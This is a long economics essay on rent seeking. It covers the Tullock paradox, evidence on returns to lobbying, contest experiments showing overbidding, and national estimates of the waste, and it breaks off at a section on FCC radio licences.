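Makovi (2015), in *The Welfare Costs of Rent-Seeking*, makes a more basic objection that several economists had raised in the late 1980s. Lobbyists are also members of society and welcome the work, so a client's spending on lobbying is a transfer to them. On this view, an economist who calls that spending a loss to society is presenting a value judgement as a fact.

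This overlooks the work lobbyists could have done instead, which is lost like the plumbing the thief could have done as a plumber. Makovi replies to such arguments that value is subjective, so nobody can say the other work is more productive. But what customers would have paid for that work reflects their own judgement of its value, not the economist's.

The objection is much stronger when it concerns the rules themselves. Makovi quotes the economist E. C. Pasour on teachers who lobby for public schools. If education is not a proper job for the state, their lobbying is a waste. If it is, the lobbying may be needed to get a good policy, and is wasteful only if the same policy could have been won with less spending. People who agree on every fact about the teachers' spending can therefore disagree about whether it is rent seeking.

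Warren Samuels and Nicholas Mercuro had made a related argument in 1984. The law always has to decide whose interests count as rights, so an economist who treats lobbying as an intrusion on existing rights has already taken the side of whoever holds them. Posner's example of a union that admits only white workers illustrates the problem. If the excluded workers campaign to end the rule, they are spending resources to obtain a share of someone else's rent. Their campaign is rent seeking on a mechanical definition, but few people would want to discourage it.

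Makovi concludes that the case against rent seeking should be a moral one, based on the wrong of forcing some people to pay for others' gains. That seems to concede too much, because people who disagree about which law is best may still agree that the contest over it need not use so many resources.

### A test for waste

One test is whether society would lose anything if all the contestants cut their effort in the same proportion. In Tullock's formula, halving everyone's spending leaves each contestant's chance of winning unchanged. If supporters and opponents of public schools both halved their spending, they would face the same odds as before and have money left over. Half the spending was therefore unnecessary, whether or not public schools are a good idea.

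A patent race gives a different answer. In Loury's model, let hᵢ be the rate at which firm i is likely to make the discovery, and H the sum of these rates for all firms. The chance that firm i has won by time t is

(hᵢ/H) × (1 − e^(−Ht))

The first part is the firm's share of the total effort, as in a lottery. The second is the chance that anyone has made the discovery yet. If every firm's rate falls by half, the first part stays the same, but society waits longer for the invention. If each of the nine laboratories in the example spends half as much and works at half the speed, the average wait grows from 13 months to about 27. Society gains $37 million if the invention is worth $100 million, and loses $37 million if it is worth $1 billion. The test therefore shows what society would give up, but someone still has to estimate its value.

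When lobbying works as a signal, the effect of a cut in spending depends on how firms respond. If the $12 million campaign cost only $6 million, firms with $10 million at stake would start paying for it too, and the regulator could no longer distinguish them from firms with more at stake. The test should therefore compare the current contest with the outcome after everyone has adjusted. The test also works less well where the absolute difference in spending decides the winner, because an equal percentage cut narrows the gap and helps whoever was behind.

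Legal spending on lawsuits over patents on existing inventions usually produces little of use. If both sides halved it, the inventions would still exist, and the main risk is that courts would make more mistakes. The size of the cut matters, as in any dispute decided on evidence, because a judge may learn a great deal on the first day of a hearing but almost nothing on the fortieth.

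## Why recorded lobbying is small beside the rents at stake

Most of the contest models predict that people will use up a large share of a privilege's value in competing for it, so a government with a great deal to give away should attract enormous spending on influence. In 1972 Tullock noticed that the American government did not. Campaign spending was about $200 million, while the programmes and regulations at stake were worth hundreds of billions. This gap, often called the Tullock paradox, is awkward for his own theory because it suggests that rent seeking may waste too little to matter much.

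### How large is the gap?

Organizations that lobby the federal government reported spending $5.33 billion in 2025, up from $4.60 billion in 2024, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. To avoid counting the same fees twice, LegiList uses the larger of two figures for each organization: the spending it reported and the payments its outside lobbyists reported receiving from it. OpenSecrets' *Lobbying firms took in a record $5 billion in 2025* puts the total at $5.08 billion. Corporations also spent a record $646 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections*. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, more than a thousand times the lobbying total.

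Most of that $7 trillion is not rent. Suppose federal policy creates rents worth just 1% of national income, far below Krueger's estimates for India and Turkey. Those rents would total about $300 billion a year, and all recorded lobbying would equal less than 2% of that amount.

The gap also appears within single industries. The table uses figures for campaign contributions from Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*

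| Industry | Contributions in 2000 | Policy at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion in procurement contracts |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports |
| Dairy producers | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion in price supports |

These comparisons exaggerate the puzzle. Defence contractors have to build the weapons, so only what they earn beyond their costs and an ordinary profit is rent. If that were 5% of the contracts, the rent would be $6.7 billion. Interest groups also spend more on lobbying than on contributions, about ten times as much in 1997 and 1998 as they gave through political action committees (PACs). If defence firms kept to that ratio, they spent around 2% of the rent on influence, which is still very little.

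### Does campaign money buy votes?

Ansolabehere and his co-authors argue that most campaign money is not an attempt to buy policy. Of the $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections, nearly $2.4 billion came from individuals. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each, which is too little to buy a favour. They seem to give for much the same reasons that people give to charity. In elections for state governor between 1976 and 2000, campaign spending per person rose in step with income. Once income was taken into account, growth in state government spending made no difference to campaign spending, although a larger government should have more rents to offer.

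Legal limits don't explain the small amounts. Only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the $10,000 limit, and 40% of the Fortune 500 companies had no PAC.

Donors may show this restraint because contributions seem to have little effect on votes. In about three-quarters of the tests in nearly 40 earlier studies, contributions had no significant effect on how members of Congress voted, or were associated with less support for the donor. The three economists ran their own test on House votes that mattered to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale of support, while a change in the member's party moved the score by more than 30. The effect of contributions disappeared when they tracked how each member's votes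 changed as that member's contributions changed. Donors apparently give to politicians who already agree with them.

The lowest estimates of what it costs to buy a vote seem doubtful, because if votes were so cheap, other industries should have rushed to buy them. One study estimated that a $3,000 contribution from the sugar industry all but guaranteed a vote for sugar subsidies in 1985. At that price, $192,000 saved a programme worth about $1 billion a year to producers.

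### A return of 22,000%

The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying concerns a 2004 tax law that temporarily let American multinationals bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) compared the tax savings that firms disclosed with their lobbying spending. Firms that lobbied for the provision spent $282.7 million and saved $62.5 billion, or more than $220 for each dollar spent. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and gained over $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2009).

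The calculation attributes the whole saving to lobbying, as if the law had no chance of passing without it. If lobbying raised the chance by ten percentage points, the expected return was about $22 per dollar. Lobbying would have broken even by raising the chance by less than half a percentage point. The estimated saving is probably also too high, because firms could have left their profits abroad and put off the tax indefinitely.

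Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to separate the effect of lobbying from the fact that firms with more foreign profits had more reason to lobby. They used differences in the politics of each firm's closest ally in Congress, on the theory that a firm with a conservative ally needs to spend less to get a tax cut. For the median firm, an extra $1 million of lobbying went with $32.35 million in tax savings. They say their method yields an upper bound. Even this figure is hard to attribute to one firm's effort, since firms that never lobbied could use the tax break too.

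The larger problem is that the study looked at a law that passed. Mazza told the Monitor that nobody knows whether such returns are normal, because the benefits of lobbying are usually impossible to measure. The public radio station WFIT (2012) noted in a report on the study that some companies probably lose money on lobbying. As in Posner's ten-firm example, the winner of a contest can make a huge return even when the contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth. A researcher who looked only at the winner would wrongly conclude that lobbying was a bargain and that little of the rent had been wasted.

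Failed lobbying can't explain the whole gap, though. For total spending to equal a $62.5 billion prize, the losers would have had to spend about twenty times the $3 billion that all organizations reported spending on federal lobbying in 2007.

### Counting the failures

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, avoided this selection problem by including proposals that failed. The study covers 538 energy policies introduced in Congress in 2007 and 2008, 45 of which became law. It follows each policy from bill to bill, since a tax credit that fails in one bill may pass in another. Kang then estimated a contest model with four groups of companies: coal, oil and gas, nuclear power, and renewable energy.

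On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by only about 0.05 percentage points. A group acting alone could raise that chance by at most 0.05 points if it spent $3 million supporting the policy, but could lower it by up to about 1.2 points if it spent the same amount opposing it. Opponents have an easier task because they need to stop a proposal at only one stage.

Such tiny effects can still be profitable. The average policy was worth an estimated $802 million to the coal group, which spent about $292,000 on each one it lobbied over. Raising the chance of such a policy by 0.09 percentage points is worth about $720,000 on average. Across the four groups, the average return was between 137% and 152% after costs, so each dollar spent returned roughly $2.40 to $2.50, far less than $220. In a summary of the work, Kang (2015) puts the total value of the policies to major oil companies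 at over $400 billion, compared with the $160 million they spent.

The estimates suggest why firms stop spending so soon. When a supporter's spending rises from $66,000 to $3 million, its effect only triples. In Tullock's formula, that pattern would correspond to a decisiveness r of about 0.3, at which two evenly matched contestants together spend 15% of the prize. Actual spending is far lower still, probably because more than nine in ten of these policies failed, leaving nobody with the prize, whereas Tullock's basic contest always has a winner.

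Kang's result cannot show whether firms spend too little on lobbying, because Kang assumes that they spend until another dollar would bring back only a dollar. The values of the policies are also very uncertain, and the average value of a coal policy could be anywhere from $195 million to $5.3 billion. The study starts when a policy is introduced, so it misses lobbying over which policies Congress considers.

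Investors seem to think that lobbying pays. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* finds that when Congress tightened the rules on lobbyists in 2007, shares in firms that lobby lost 0.7% over three days and 1.4% over 21 days, relative to the returns expected from the market's movements. If competition used up every rent, restricting lobbying should have cost those firms little.

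### Hidden transfers

Tullock's preferred explanation was that voters punish open giveaways. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) retells his example of a city that wants to favour its bus drivers. Voters would notice a large pay rise, so the city runs nearly empty buses on unprofitable routes, which increases the demand for drivers.

Suppose the extra routes cost $10 million and the drivers gain $3 million. The other $7 million goes on fuel, vehicles and labour for a service that hardly anyone uses. If people spend half of the $3 million prize competing for it, that adds $1.5 million, and the total waste is $8.5 million. An open gift of $10 million would waste $5 million at the same rate, all of it on competing for the gift. The hidden transfer therefore produces less lobbying but more waste. If many rents take this form, low spending on influence is a poor guide to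 what they cost.

Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1983. In his model, groups that want a transfer compete with the taxpayers who would pay for it. Suppose two programmes each give farmers $100 million, but one costs taxpayers $110 million and the other $180 million. Taxpayers have more reason to fight the second. Becker concluded that political competition favours transfers with a low deadweight loss. Under this view, governments would raise bus drivers' pay rather than run empty buses.

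Hillman and Ursprung object that Becker left the groups' own spending out of the social cost when he called the result efficient. Becker acknowledged in 1985 that this spending should be included, and suggested that groups might agree to waste less by limiting campaign contributions. On his view, the remaining waste is therefore mostly the cost of the contest itself, and since recorded spending is low, total waste would be low too.

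The two economists disagree mainly about whether the people who pay for a policy will oppose it. In 2003 Toke Aidt showed that Becker's conclusion requires every group to be organized and active. Taxpayers may prefer to stay passive, and their incentive to do so is strongest when a policy's marginal deadweight cost is high, so the inefficient policy can win. Kang's data partly support this objection. Energy groups lobbied on 460 policies but took opposite sides on only 167 of them, although the model leaves out environmental groups, which may have opposed some of the rest.

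The sugar programme also seems to fit Tullock's account better than Becker's. A government study cited by Ansolabehere and colleagues estimated that it cost consumers $1.1 billion a year around 1990, or a little over $4 per American. A cash payment of that size to sugar producers would have been easy to attack. Few shoppers knew what sugar would have cost without the programme, and even those who did had only about $4 a year to gain from fighting it.

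### Free riding, cheap politicians and closed contests

Tullock's other explanation was free riding within groups, which reduces the waste but also weakens opposition to bad rules. But industries often manage to cooperate. Eight of the 55 biggest spenders in Kang's data were trade associations, and more than 50 multinationals formed a coalition to lobby for the 2004 tax break. Free riding also cannot explain why a defence contractor spends so little to win a contract that no other firm will share.

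Lobbying spending may be small because politicians have little to sell. Ansolabehere and colleagues point out that candidates can raise most of what they need from individuals, so they don't depend on any one interest group. In *The Market for Political Influence*, an unpublished paper, Shah stresses that neither side can rely on the other. A politician may lose office before delivering a favour, and a firm that already has its favour has no reason to keep paying. If a politician can deliver a rule worth $100 million only one time in ten, the promise is worth $10 million. If this explanation is right, both the spending and the waste are small because influence is worth much less than the policies.

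In other models, politicians compete for money from a few large donors and sell them valuable favours for very little. Large sums would then move from the public to the donors with hardly any waste. Ansolabehere and his co-authors doubt this, because such bargains should attract new donors, yet most firms give nothing.

However, new donors might be unable to enter the contest. An official who grants a privilege gains nothing from the hours lawyers spend competing for it, but can take a share of what the winner has left. Officials therefore have a reason to keep the contest small. Elizabeth I and James I of England granted monopolies over ordinary goods such as salt, starch and playing cards, and the Crown could then tax the holders. If a contest among a few insiders leaves them with a surplus to share, it wastes less than an open one, but it may transfer just as much.

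It is hard to keep a contest closed. If several offices can issue the same licence, an applicant who fails at one can try another. People may also compete to become insiders, as Krueger argued they do for official posts that bring in bribes. A ruler who expects to lose power soon also has little reason to preserve a surplus that a successor will collect.

The argument implies that dictatorships might waste relatively little on rent seeking, because a secure dictator should be best placed to limit the contest. Hillman and Ursprung expect the opposite, because dictators need not hide their favours and people in dictatorships can seek favours for themselves instead of through groups that suffer from free riding. The case studies they cite, from African autocracies and communist countries, describe rent seeking as widespread, which supports their view. But those studies don't measure how much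 of the rents' value people use up in seeking them.

### Paying to avoid a loss

Some spending on influence is meant to prevent a new cost rather than win a new privilege. In 1987 the legal scholar Fred McChesney described this as rent extraction, in which politicians threaten to impose a cost and then accept payment for not doing so. Suppose a legislator proposes a tax that would cost an industry $100 million. The industry raises $5 million in contributions and spends another $5 million on lobbyists, and the legislator drops the proposal. The industry has spent $10 million, but an economist looking for new rents would find none.

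The $5 million in contributions is a transfer, while the lobbyists' work wastes up to $5 million. The threat may do further damage if companies avoid investments that would make them attractive targets. Temporary tax breaks can work similarly, because the firms that depend on them have to keep lobbying to renew them.

The recent rise in lobbying may partly reflect spending of this kind. The Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* attributes the rise to erratic federal policy, which gives companies a reason to seek tariff exemptions as well as subsidies. The number of filings on trade rose by 42% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. A filing doesn't show whether a threat was meant to extract money, and a tariff may have other purposes. But if some of the $5.33 billion was spent on avoiding losses, even less of it was spent on pursuing new rents. McChesney's argument therefore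 widens Tullock's gap and adds a kind of waste that Tullock's rectangle leaves out.

### Spending that nobody records

Official lobbying totals leave out a good deal. People generally don't have to register as lobbyists for a client if they spend less than 20% of their time for that client on lobbying, according to The Hilltop (2026), a student newspaper in Washington. Randy Kim argues in *The Abundance Movement's Blindside*, an opinion piece in The Sling, that many lobbyists responded to the 2007 rules by calling themselves strategic consultants and carrying on as before. Companies and wealthy individuals can also fund lawsuits, academic research and advocacy groups that don't have to name their donors. Kim thinks money moved into these channels after the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which allowed unlimited independent spending on elections.

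Unrecorded spending probably explains part of the gap between recorded lobbying and the rents at stake, but it would have to be huge to explain all of it. If true spending on federal influence were ten times the recorded lobbying total, it would be about $53 billion a year. If rents were 1% of national income, they would total $300 billion a year, more than five times that amount.

Other costs of competing for rents, such as Turkey's idle machinery and the American airlines' spending on service, would not appear in lobbying records even if disclosure were perfect.

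## Measuring the waste

To calculate a dissipation rate, a researcher has to know what a prize was worth and what every contestant spent on it, and both are usually hard to find out. Losing firms have no reason to publish what they spent, and Hillman and Long point out that people may deny that any rent seeking took place. Economists therefore stage small contests in which they can record everything, and estimate the cost for whole countries from whatever figures exist.

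### Contests for a few dollars

Millner and Pratt (1989), in *An experimental investigation of efficient rent-seeking*, ran the first laboratory test of Tullock's lottery. Participants competed in pairs for $8, and the pairs changed from round to round. Each participant could spend up to $12 and lost whatever they spent. With r = 1, each should spend $2 in equilibrium, or half the prize between them. On average they spent $2.24 each, or 56% of the prize in total.

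Millner and Pratt also tried r = 3, for which Tullock's formula gives total spending of 150% of the prize, but the pairs spent only 84%. The 150% figure is not an equilibrium, so the shortfall is not the serious failure of the theory it seemed to be. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, found a solution that puts average spending in this experiment just below 100% of the prize, and they considered the results consistent with it. The experiment also let participants react to each other's bids within a time limit, whereas the model has them choose simultaneously.

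Most later experiments set r at 1 and use more rounds. In one experiment by Roman Sheremeta, groups of four competed for a prize of 120 units of laboratory money, which participants later exchanged for cash. Each person could spend up to 120 units a round, and the groups changed after each of the 30 rounds. In equilibrium, each person would spend 22.5 units a round. Participants spent 34.1 on average, so the average group spent about 136 units competing for a prize of 120.

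Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies of this kind. In 28 of them, people spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, which experimenters call overbidding. The median excess was 72%.

Contestants can overbid without over-dissipation, which occurs when their combined spending exceeds the value of the prize. If two contestants each overspend by 72%, they use up 86% of the prize instead of 50%. Four contestants who do the same use up 129%. The averages that Sheremeta lists imply a median dissipation rate of about 75% in two-person contests and 143% in four-person contests. In 12 of the 13 four-person experiments, contestants used up at least the whole prize. The exception limited each person's spending to 20 units when the prize was 72.

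Overspending gets worse as contests get larger. Lim, Matros and Turocy, whose results are in the review, ran the same contest with groups of two, four and nine people. Theory predicts total spending, or dissipation, of 50%, 75% and 89% of the prize's value. The groups actually spent 65%, 121% and 293%. People who keep overspending must either misjudge their chances or want something besides the money.

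The result also depends on the type of contest. People often overspend in all-pay auctions too, though less reliably when there are only two bidders. In tournaments, where effort and luck together determine who ranks first, Sheremeta reports that average effort is close to the prediction.

### Why people overspend

The simplest explanation is that people make mistakes. Someone who picks an amount at random spends half their budget on average, so a bigger budget leaves more room for error. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four and a prize of 120. The equilibrium was 22.5 whether people had budgets of 60 or 40. They spent an average of 29.3 with budgets of 60 and 21.0 with budgets of 40. Random choices would have averaged 30 and 20.

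This fits the idea of mistakes well, although people may also spend more when they feel richer. In *Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets*, Shogren and Baik (1991) found that spending matched the theory when participants had a table showing the expected payoff from each choice. But they also capped spending at 24 for a prize of 32, so the table may not be the only reason for the match.

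Mistakes in these contests are hard to notice. Suppose four people compete for $100 and three of them each spend the equilibrium amount of $18.75. If the fourth person spends twice as much, that person's expected profit falls from $6.25 to $2.50, but they still make money on average. In any one round they either win or lose, so they learn little about whether they spent too much.

Some people also enjoy winning. After one experiment, Sheremeta asked participants to bid for a prize of zero and told them they would still have to pay their bids. More than 40% bid anyway, and those who bid more for this prize had generally bid more for real prizes. Some may have been confused or thought the experimenter wanted a bid.

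If winning is worth an extra w to each contestant, equilibrium spending rises to

x = (n − 1)(V + w) / n²

To explain an excess of 72% by itself, the pleasure of winning would therefore have to be worth 72% of the prize. That is $5.76 for an $8 prize, which is imaginable in a game. For a $100 million licence it would be $72 million, and it is hard to believe a company would pay that much for the satisfaction of beating a competitor.

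Others want to do better than their rivals, even at some cost to themselves. Mago, Savikhin and Sheremeta classified 67% of their participants as status seekers of this kind. They also found that participants spent less when they could see photographs of their opponents, perhaps because it is less pleasant to compete with someone whose face you have seen.

Misjudged odds are a less convincing explanation for overspending in small contests. People tend to overrate small chances and underrate large ones. In a model that Sheremeta describes, this lowers each person's spending in a two-person contest from 25% of the prize to 13%. With 15 contestants, who each have a much smaller chance of winning, it raises spending from about 6% each to 7%.

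These explanations can all be partly right. In *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, Sheremeta (2016) tested the roles of mistakes, biases, the pleasure of winning and rivalry in a single eight-part experiment and found significant support for the existing theories.

### From the laboratory to the lobby

People usually start by spending far too much, and although they cut back over 20 or 30 rounds, they still finish above the equilibrium. In one experiment, overbidding fell further over 60 rounds when participants could see what everyone had spent. Luck interferes with learning, since people who have just won a round tend to spend more in the next.

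Several differences suggest that companies would overspend less than people do in experiments. Sheremeta and Zhang found that pairs of people who decided together spent 25% less than individuals did, and companies rarely leave a large lobbying budget to one person. People also spend less when they have earned their money than when the experimenter gave it to them. When two contestants can talk, they usually agree to spend almost nothing. Companies that lobby the same official year after year may find similar ways to limit their spending.

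Professional experience is a weaker safeguard. In Potters and van Winden's lobbying experiment, the public affairs officers bluffed as often as the students. Lyons and colleagues reported in 2020 that high-status lobbyists for private interests in Washington tend to overrate their achievements and success, which could lead them or their clients to spend too much.

The small stakes seem a bigger problem than the use of students. The experiments also fix the number of contestants and always award the prize. Outside the laboratory, a firm that expects to lose can stay out, one that keeps losing may run out of money, and most of the energy policies Kang studied never became law. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply a country's rents by 143% to estimate its waste. The experiments are better evidence that adding contestants can increase waste by more than the theory predicts, provided that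 those contestants take part.

### Adding up the rents

The oldest way to estimate the cost for a whole economy is to add up the rents and assume that people spend an equal amount competing for them. Krueger did this for India and Turkey, with reservations about competition, and Posner did it for American regulation.

Cowling and Mueller applied the method to large American and British companies in 1978. They inferred each firm's demand from its profit margin, whereas Harberger had assumed that a 1% price rise cuts sales by 1% in every industry. A firm that maximizes its profit sets a margin, as a share of price, equal to 1/e, where e is the elasticity of demand for its product. A firm with a 20% margin must therefore face an elasticity of 5. If it cut its price by 20%, to the competitive level, its sales would double.

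This makes the triangle much larger. Suppose the firm sells $100 million of goods a year, including $20 million of monopoly profit. With an elasticity of 5, the triangle is half of 20% × 5 × 20% of sales, or $10 million. That is half the profit, and the triangle would be half the profit at any other elasticity too. Harberger's assumption would have given a triangle of $2 million.

Cowling and Mueller then added advertising and after-tax profits as costs of winning and keeping the monopoly. Their estimates for the United States ranged from about 4% to 13% of the corporate sector's output, depending on what they included. The lower estimate does not assume any rent seeking. The higher one assumes that advertising is useless to buyers and that firms spent an amount equal to the profits still in their accounts. Failed rivals may have spent that much, but this cannot be checked from the accounts.

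*Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) gives a much larger estimate, 30% to 45% of GNP in 1980–81, compared with Krueger's 7.3% of national income for 1964. It includes controls on capital, goods and labour markets as well as foreign trade, which explains at least part of the difference. Import licences may therefore have been a small part of the problem. But Mohammad and Whalley equated the cost of rent seeking with the value of the rents, as an approximation.

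That approximation is hard to accept at this scale. Around two-thirds of Indian workers were in farming at the time. If people had used up resources worth 30% to 45% of GNP, rent seeking would have taken a huge share of the labour and capital outside agriculture, unless farmers were doing a lot of it too. A more natural reading is that controls moved a lot of income around, and that much of it went to people who had spent less than they received.

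### Counting lawyers and locks

Another method is to count the resources that people seem to use to seek or resist transfers, instead of measuring the rents. This doesn't require assuming full dissipation, but researchers have to decide which activities to count.

In *The social cost of rent-seeking*, Laband and Sophocleus (1988) published what they called "first estimates" for the United States. According to *No Free Lunch*, an economics textbook, the cost came to over 20% of output in 1985, based on a crude measure of unproductive legal work. Legal services then made up only a little over 1% of the American economy, so an estimate of 20% must include a great deal of lost production outside legal services that is attributed to lawyers.

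The paper appeared in *Public Choice*, which Tullock edited. An unusual note invites readers to improve on the paper. It says that the paper's weaknesses are obvious and that the editor wanted to get research started, but "can think of no way of doing better".

Laband tried again with George McClintock in *The Transfer Society*. They added up some twenty categories of spending and got about $549 billion for 1997, or roughly 6% of American output. The Independent Institute's reviewer questioned whether the country was losing that much, and noted that the book does not make clear whether all these costs come from rent seeking. The five largest categories made up nearly three-quarters of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on whether those five belong in it.

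Job titles often don't reveal whether someone is seeking rents. A lawyer may sue over a worthless patent one week and draft a contract that helps two firms trade the next week. Tollison argued that locks and guards are not always waste. Estimates of the waste are too high if they count all spending on lawyers, locks and guards, and too low if they omit Krueger's idle machinery and undersized import businesses, and nobody knows which error is larger.

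Russell Sobel and Thomas Garrett separated some of the lobbying from ordinary legal work by comparing American state capitals with other cities. If a capital has more lawyers and other workers in trades that suit lobbying than an otherwise similar city, the extra people are probably there because of the government. Suppose a capital has 3,000 lawyers and a similar city has 2,000. Sobel and Garrett would attribute only the extra 1,000 to politics.

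This is a clear improvement, although some of the extra lawyers may help write or enforce sensible laws. The comparison also misses rent seeking outside the capital, such as in factories hundreds of miles away.

### Where talented people work

Even an accurate count of lobbyists and their pay could understate the loss. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1991 that rent seeking may do the most harm by attracting talented people. Able people choose the work that pays best for their ability. When they seek rents instead of starting firms, they mostly redistribute what others have made, and other people lose the benefit of the innovations they would have produced.

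Suppose a gifted graduate can earn $300,000 a year either as a lobbyist or by running a new company. The company's products would be worth $1 million a year more to customers than they pay for them. If the graduate chooses lobbying, society loses $1.3 million a year, but counting only the lobbyist's salary puts the loss at $300,000. The salary would equal the full loss if the graduate's next-best job benefited nobody else.

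Murphy and his co-authors found that countries grew faster where more university students chose engineering and more slowly where more chose law. This is suggestive, but a corrupt government could produce the same pattern by both slowing growth and making law the best career. In that case, moving students from law to engineering would do little good, because the most profitable work would still be winning favors from the government. Lawyers also staff the courts that protect investors, so a country can have too few of them.

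### Rent seeking in a model of Europe

*The social cost of rent seeking in Europe* (Angelopoulos, Philippopoulos and Vassilatos, 2009) used a model to estimate what nobody had measured. In the model, identical households divide their time between leisure, productive work and rent seeking. They compete for part of tax revenue, which they receive as subsidies, transfers or tax breaks. Each household's share of that part equals its share of the total time spent on rent seeking, as in Tullock's lottery with r = 1 and a very large number of contestants. The total amount households take rises with the total time they spend on rent seeking.

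In the model, households move time from work to rent seeking until an hour of each pays the same, much as Krueger's farmers leave farming to seek licences. With euro area figures from 1980 to 2003, the model implies that households spend 11.9% of their working time on rent seeking and capture 18% of tax revenue, worth 7% of output.

If dissipation is complete, the social cost in Angelopoulos and colleagues' model is higher than the 7% they give. An hour of rent seeking brings in as much as an hour of work does after tax, so the time is worth 7% of output to the people who spend it. But society also loses the tax they would have paid on their wages. At the model's income tax rate of 28%, the work they gave up was worth 7% ÷ 0.72, or about 9.7% of output.

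In the model, rents range from 16% of output in Greece to essentially none in Ireland and the Netherlands. They come to 13% in Portugal, 12% in Italy, 10% in Germany, 4% in France and 1% in Finland. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the Greek and Portuguese figures to weak institutions and the German one to high taxes, which leave more revenue to compete for. Their measure of how easily rent seeking succeeds in each country agrees fairly well with a separate index of the quality of government.

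That agreement is encouraging, but nobody observed the rent seeking directly. The model calculates how much productive work people should do, given their pay, taxes and consumption, and treats the rest of their working time as rent seeking. If Greeks work long hours for another reason, such as fear of losing their jobs, the model counts the extra hours as rent seeking too. The estimates also depend on the model's assumptions. Under the assumption that public investment does not make firms more productive, the share of working time falls from 11.9% to 8.3%, and the share of tax revenue falls from 18% to 12.6%.

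The calculation includes only privileges that pass through the government's budget. Import licences and protected monopolies, which were Krueger's and Tullock's main examples, would add to the total.

### Workers in the wrong firms

Lobbying can also do harm after the contest is over, by making favoured firms too large. Suppose a subsidy draws 100 workers from a firm where each produces $100,000 a year to one where each produces $80,000. The country loses $2 million a year in output, even if the subsidized firm spent almost nothing on lobbying. This loss comes from the privilege itself, like the deadweight-loss triangle, and is additional to anything spent on winning it.

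Huneeus and Kim (2018), in *The Effects of Firms’ Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, studied this effect in American companies. Large firms lobby more, so a simple comparison cannot show whether lobbying made them large. Huneeus and Kim therefore looked at politicians whose districts were close to a firm's headquarters. When one moves to a more important committee, the firm's connection becomes more valuable even though the firm has done nothing. They found that 10% more lobbying leads to 3% more revenue.

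For a company with $1 billion in revenue and a $1 million lobbying budget, that means spending another $100,000 on lobbying brings in $30 million in revenue. If a tenth of that is profit, the company gains $3 million, or thirty times what it spent. A return that high raises the same doubt as the cheap votes for sugar subsidies, since firms should have spent more until the return fell. Some of the gain may come from having a powerful ally nearby rather than from the lobbying. In a later version, Huneeus and Kim put their results into a model of the whole economy and concluded that the economy would do better without lobbying.

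Choi (2021), in *Lobbying, Trade, and Misallocation*, shows that lobbying can also raise productivity. If taxes and regulations fall most heavily on the most productive firms, those firms are smaller than they should be. When they win relief by lobbying, they expand and hire workers who were producing less elsewhere. Malkov (2021), in *Lobbying, Trade, and Endogenous Misallocation*, a discussion of Choi's work, reports that American productivity would be 4% to 7% lower without lobbying.

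The disagreement is mostly about which firms government treats worst before anyone lobbies. In Choi's case, as in Bhagwati's example, lobbying helps only because it offsets an existing distortion, and removing the distortion would be better still. But if the distortion stays, banning lobbying might make the country poorer, even though lobbying uses up resources.

### Rents and spending side by side

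The national estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The table separates the value of the rents from the resources people used to compete for them. For the experiments, it gives the median dissipation rates implied by Sheremeta's review.

| Estimate | Value of the rents | Resources used |
|---|---|---|
| Sheremeta, two-person experiments | Known prize | About 75% of the prize, observed |
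| Sheremeta, four-person experiments | Known prize | About 143% of the prize, observed |
| Krueger, India, 1964 | 7.3% of national income | Not measured |
| Mohammad and Whalley, India, 1980–81 | 30–45% of GNP | Assumed equal to the rents |
| Cowling and Mueller, United States, 1960s | Up to 13% of corporate output, including triangles and advertising | Only advertising measured |
| Laband and Sophocleus, United States, 1985 | Not measured | Over 20% of output, from a crude measure of legal work |
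| Laband and McClintock, United States, 1997 | Not measured | About 6% of output, if every category belongs |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues, euro area, 1980–2003 | 7% of output, from a model | 11.9% of working time, from the same model |
| Recorded federal lobbying, United States, 2025 | Not measured | About 0.02% of national income |

The figure in the last row is a thousandth of the estimate for 1985. Some of the gap exists because lobbying records are incomplete, but most of it probably comes from the 1985 method.

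Ignacio del Rosal reviewed this literature in *The Empirical Measurement of Rent‐Seeking Costs* (2011) and again in 2019. In the second review, he found dissipation far from complete, called the cost "elusive" and warned against assuming full dissipation without further explanation. His warning implies that better data on rents alone won't settle how large the cost is. Mohammad and Whalley's estimate for India in 1980–81 would fall to between 15% and 22.5% of GNP if people used up half of the rents, and to between 3% and 4.5% if they used up a tenth.

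## Radio licences: hearings, lotteries and auctions

In the United States, a company that wants to run a television station or a mobile phone network needs a licence to transmit on particular frequencies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has chosen among rival applicants by hearing, lottery and auction. The licences stayed much the same while the method changed, so they are unusually good evidence of how a government's method of giving out a rent affects the waste from competing for it.

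Licences are valuable because they are scarce. Two stations on one frequency in the same city would interfere with each other, so some limit makes sense, but the FCC often issued fewer licences than it could have. Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (1998) cites the economist Harvey Levin's estimate that about 80% of the profits of VHF television stations were rents from their licences.

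### Hearings in the public interest

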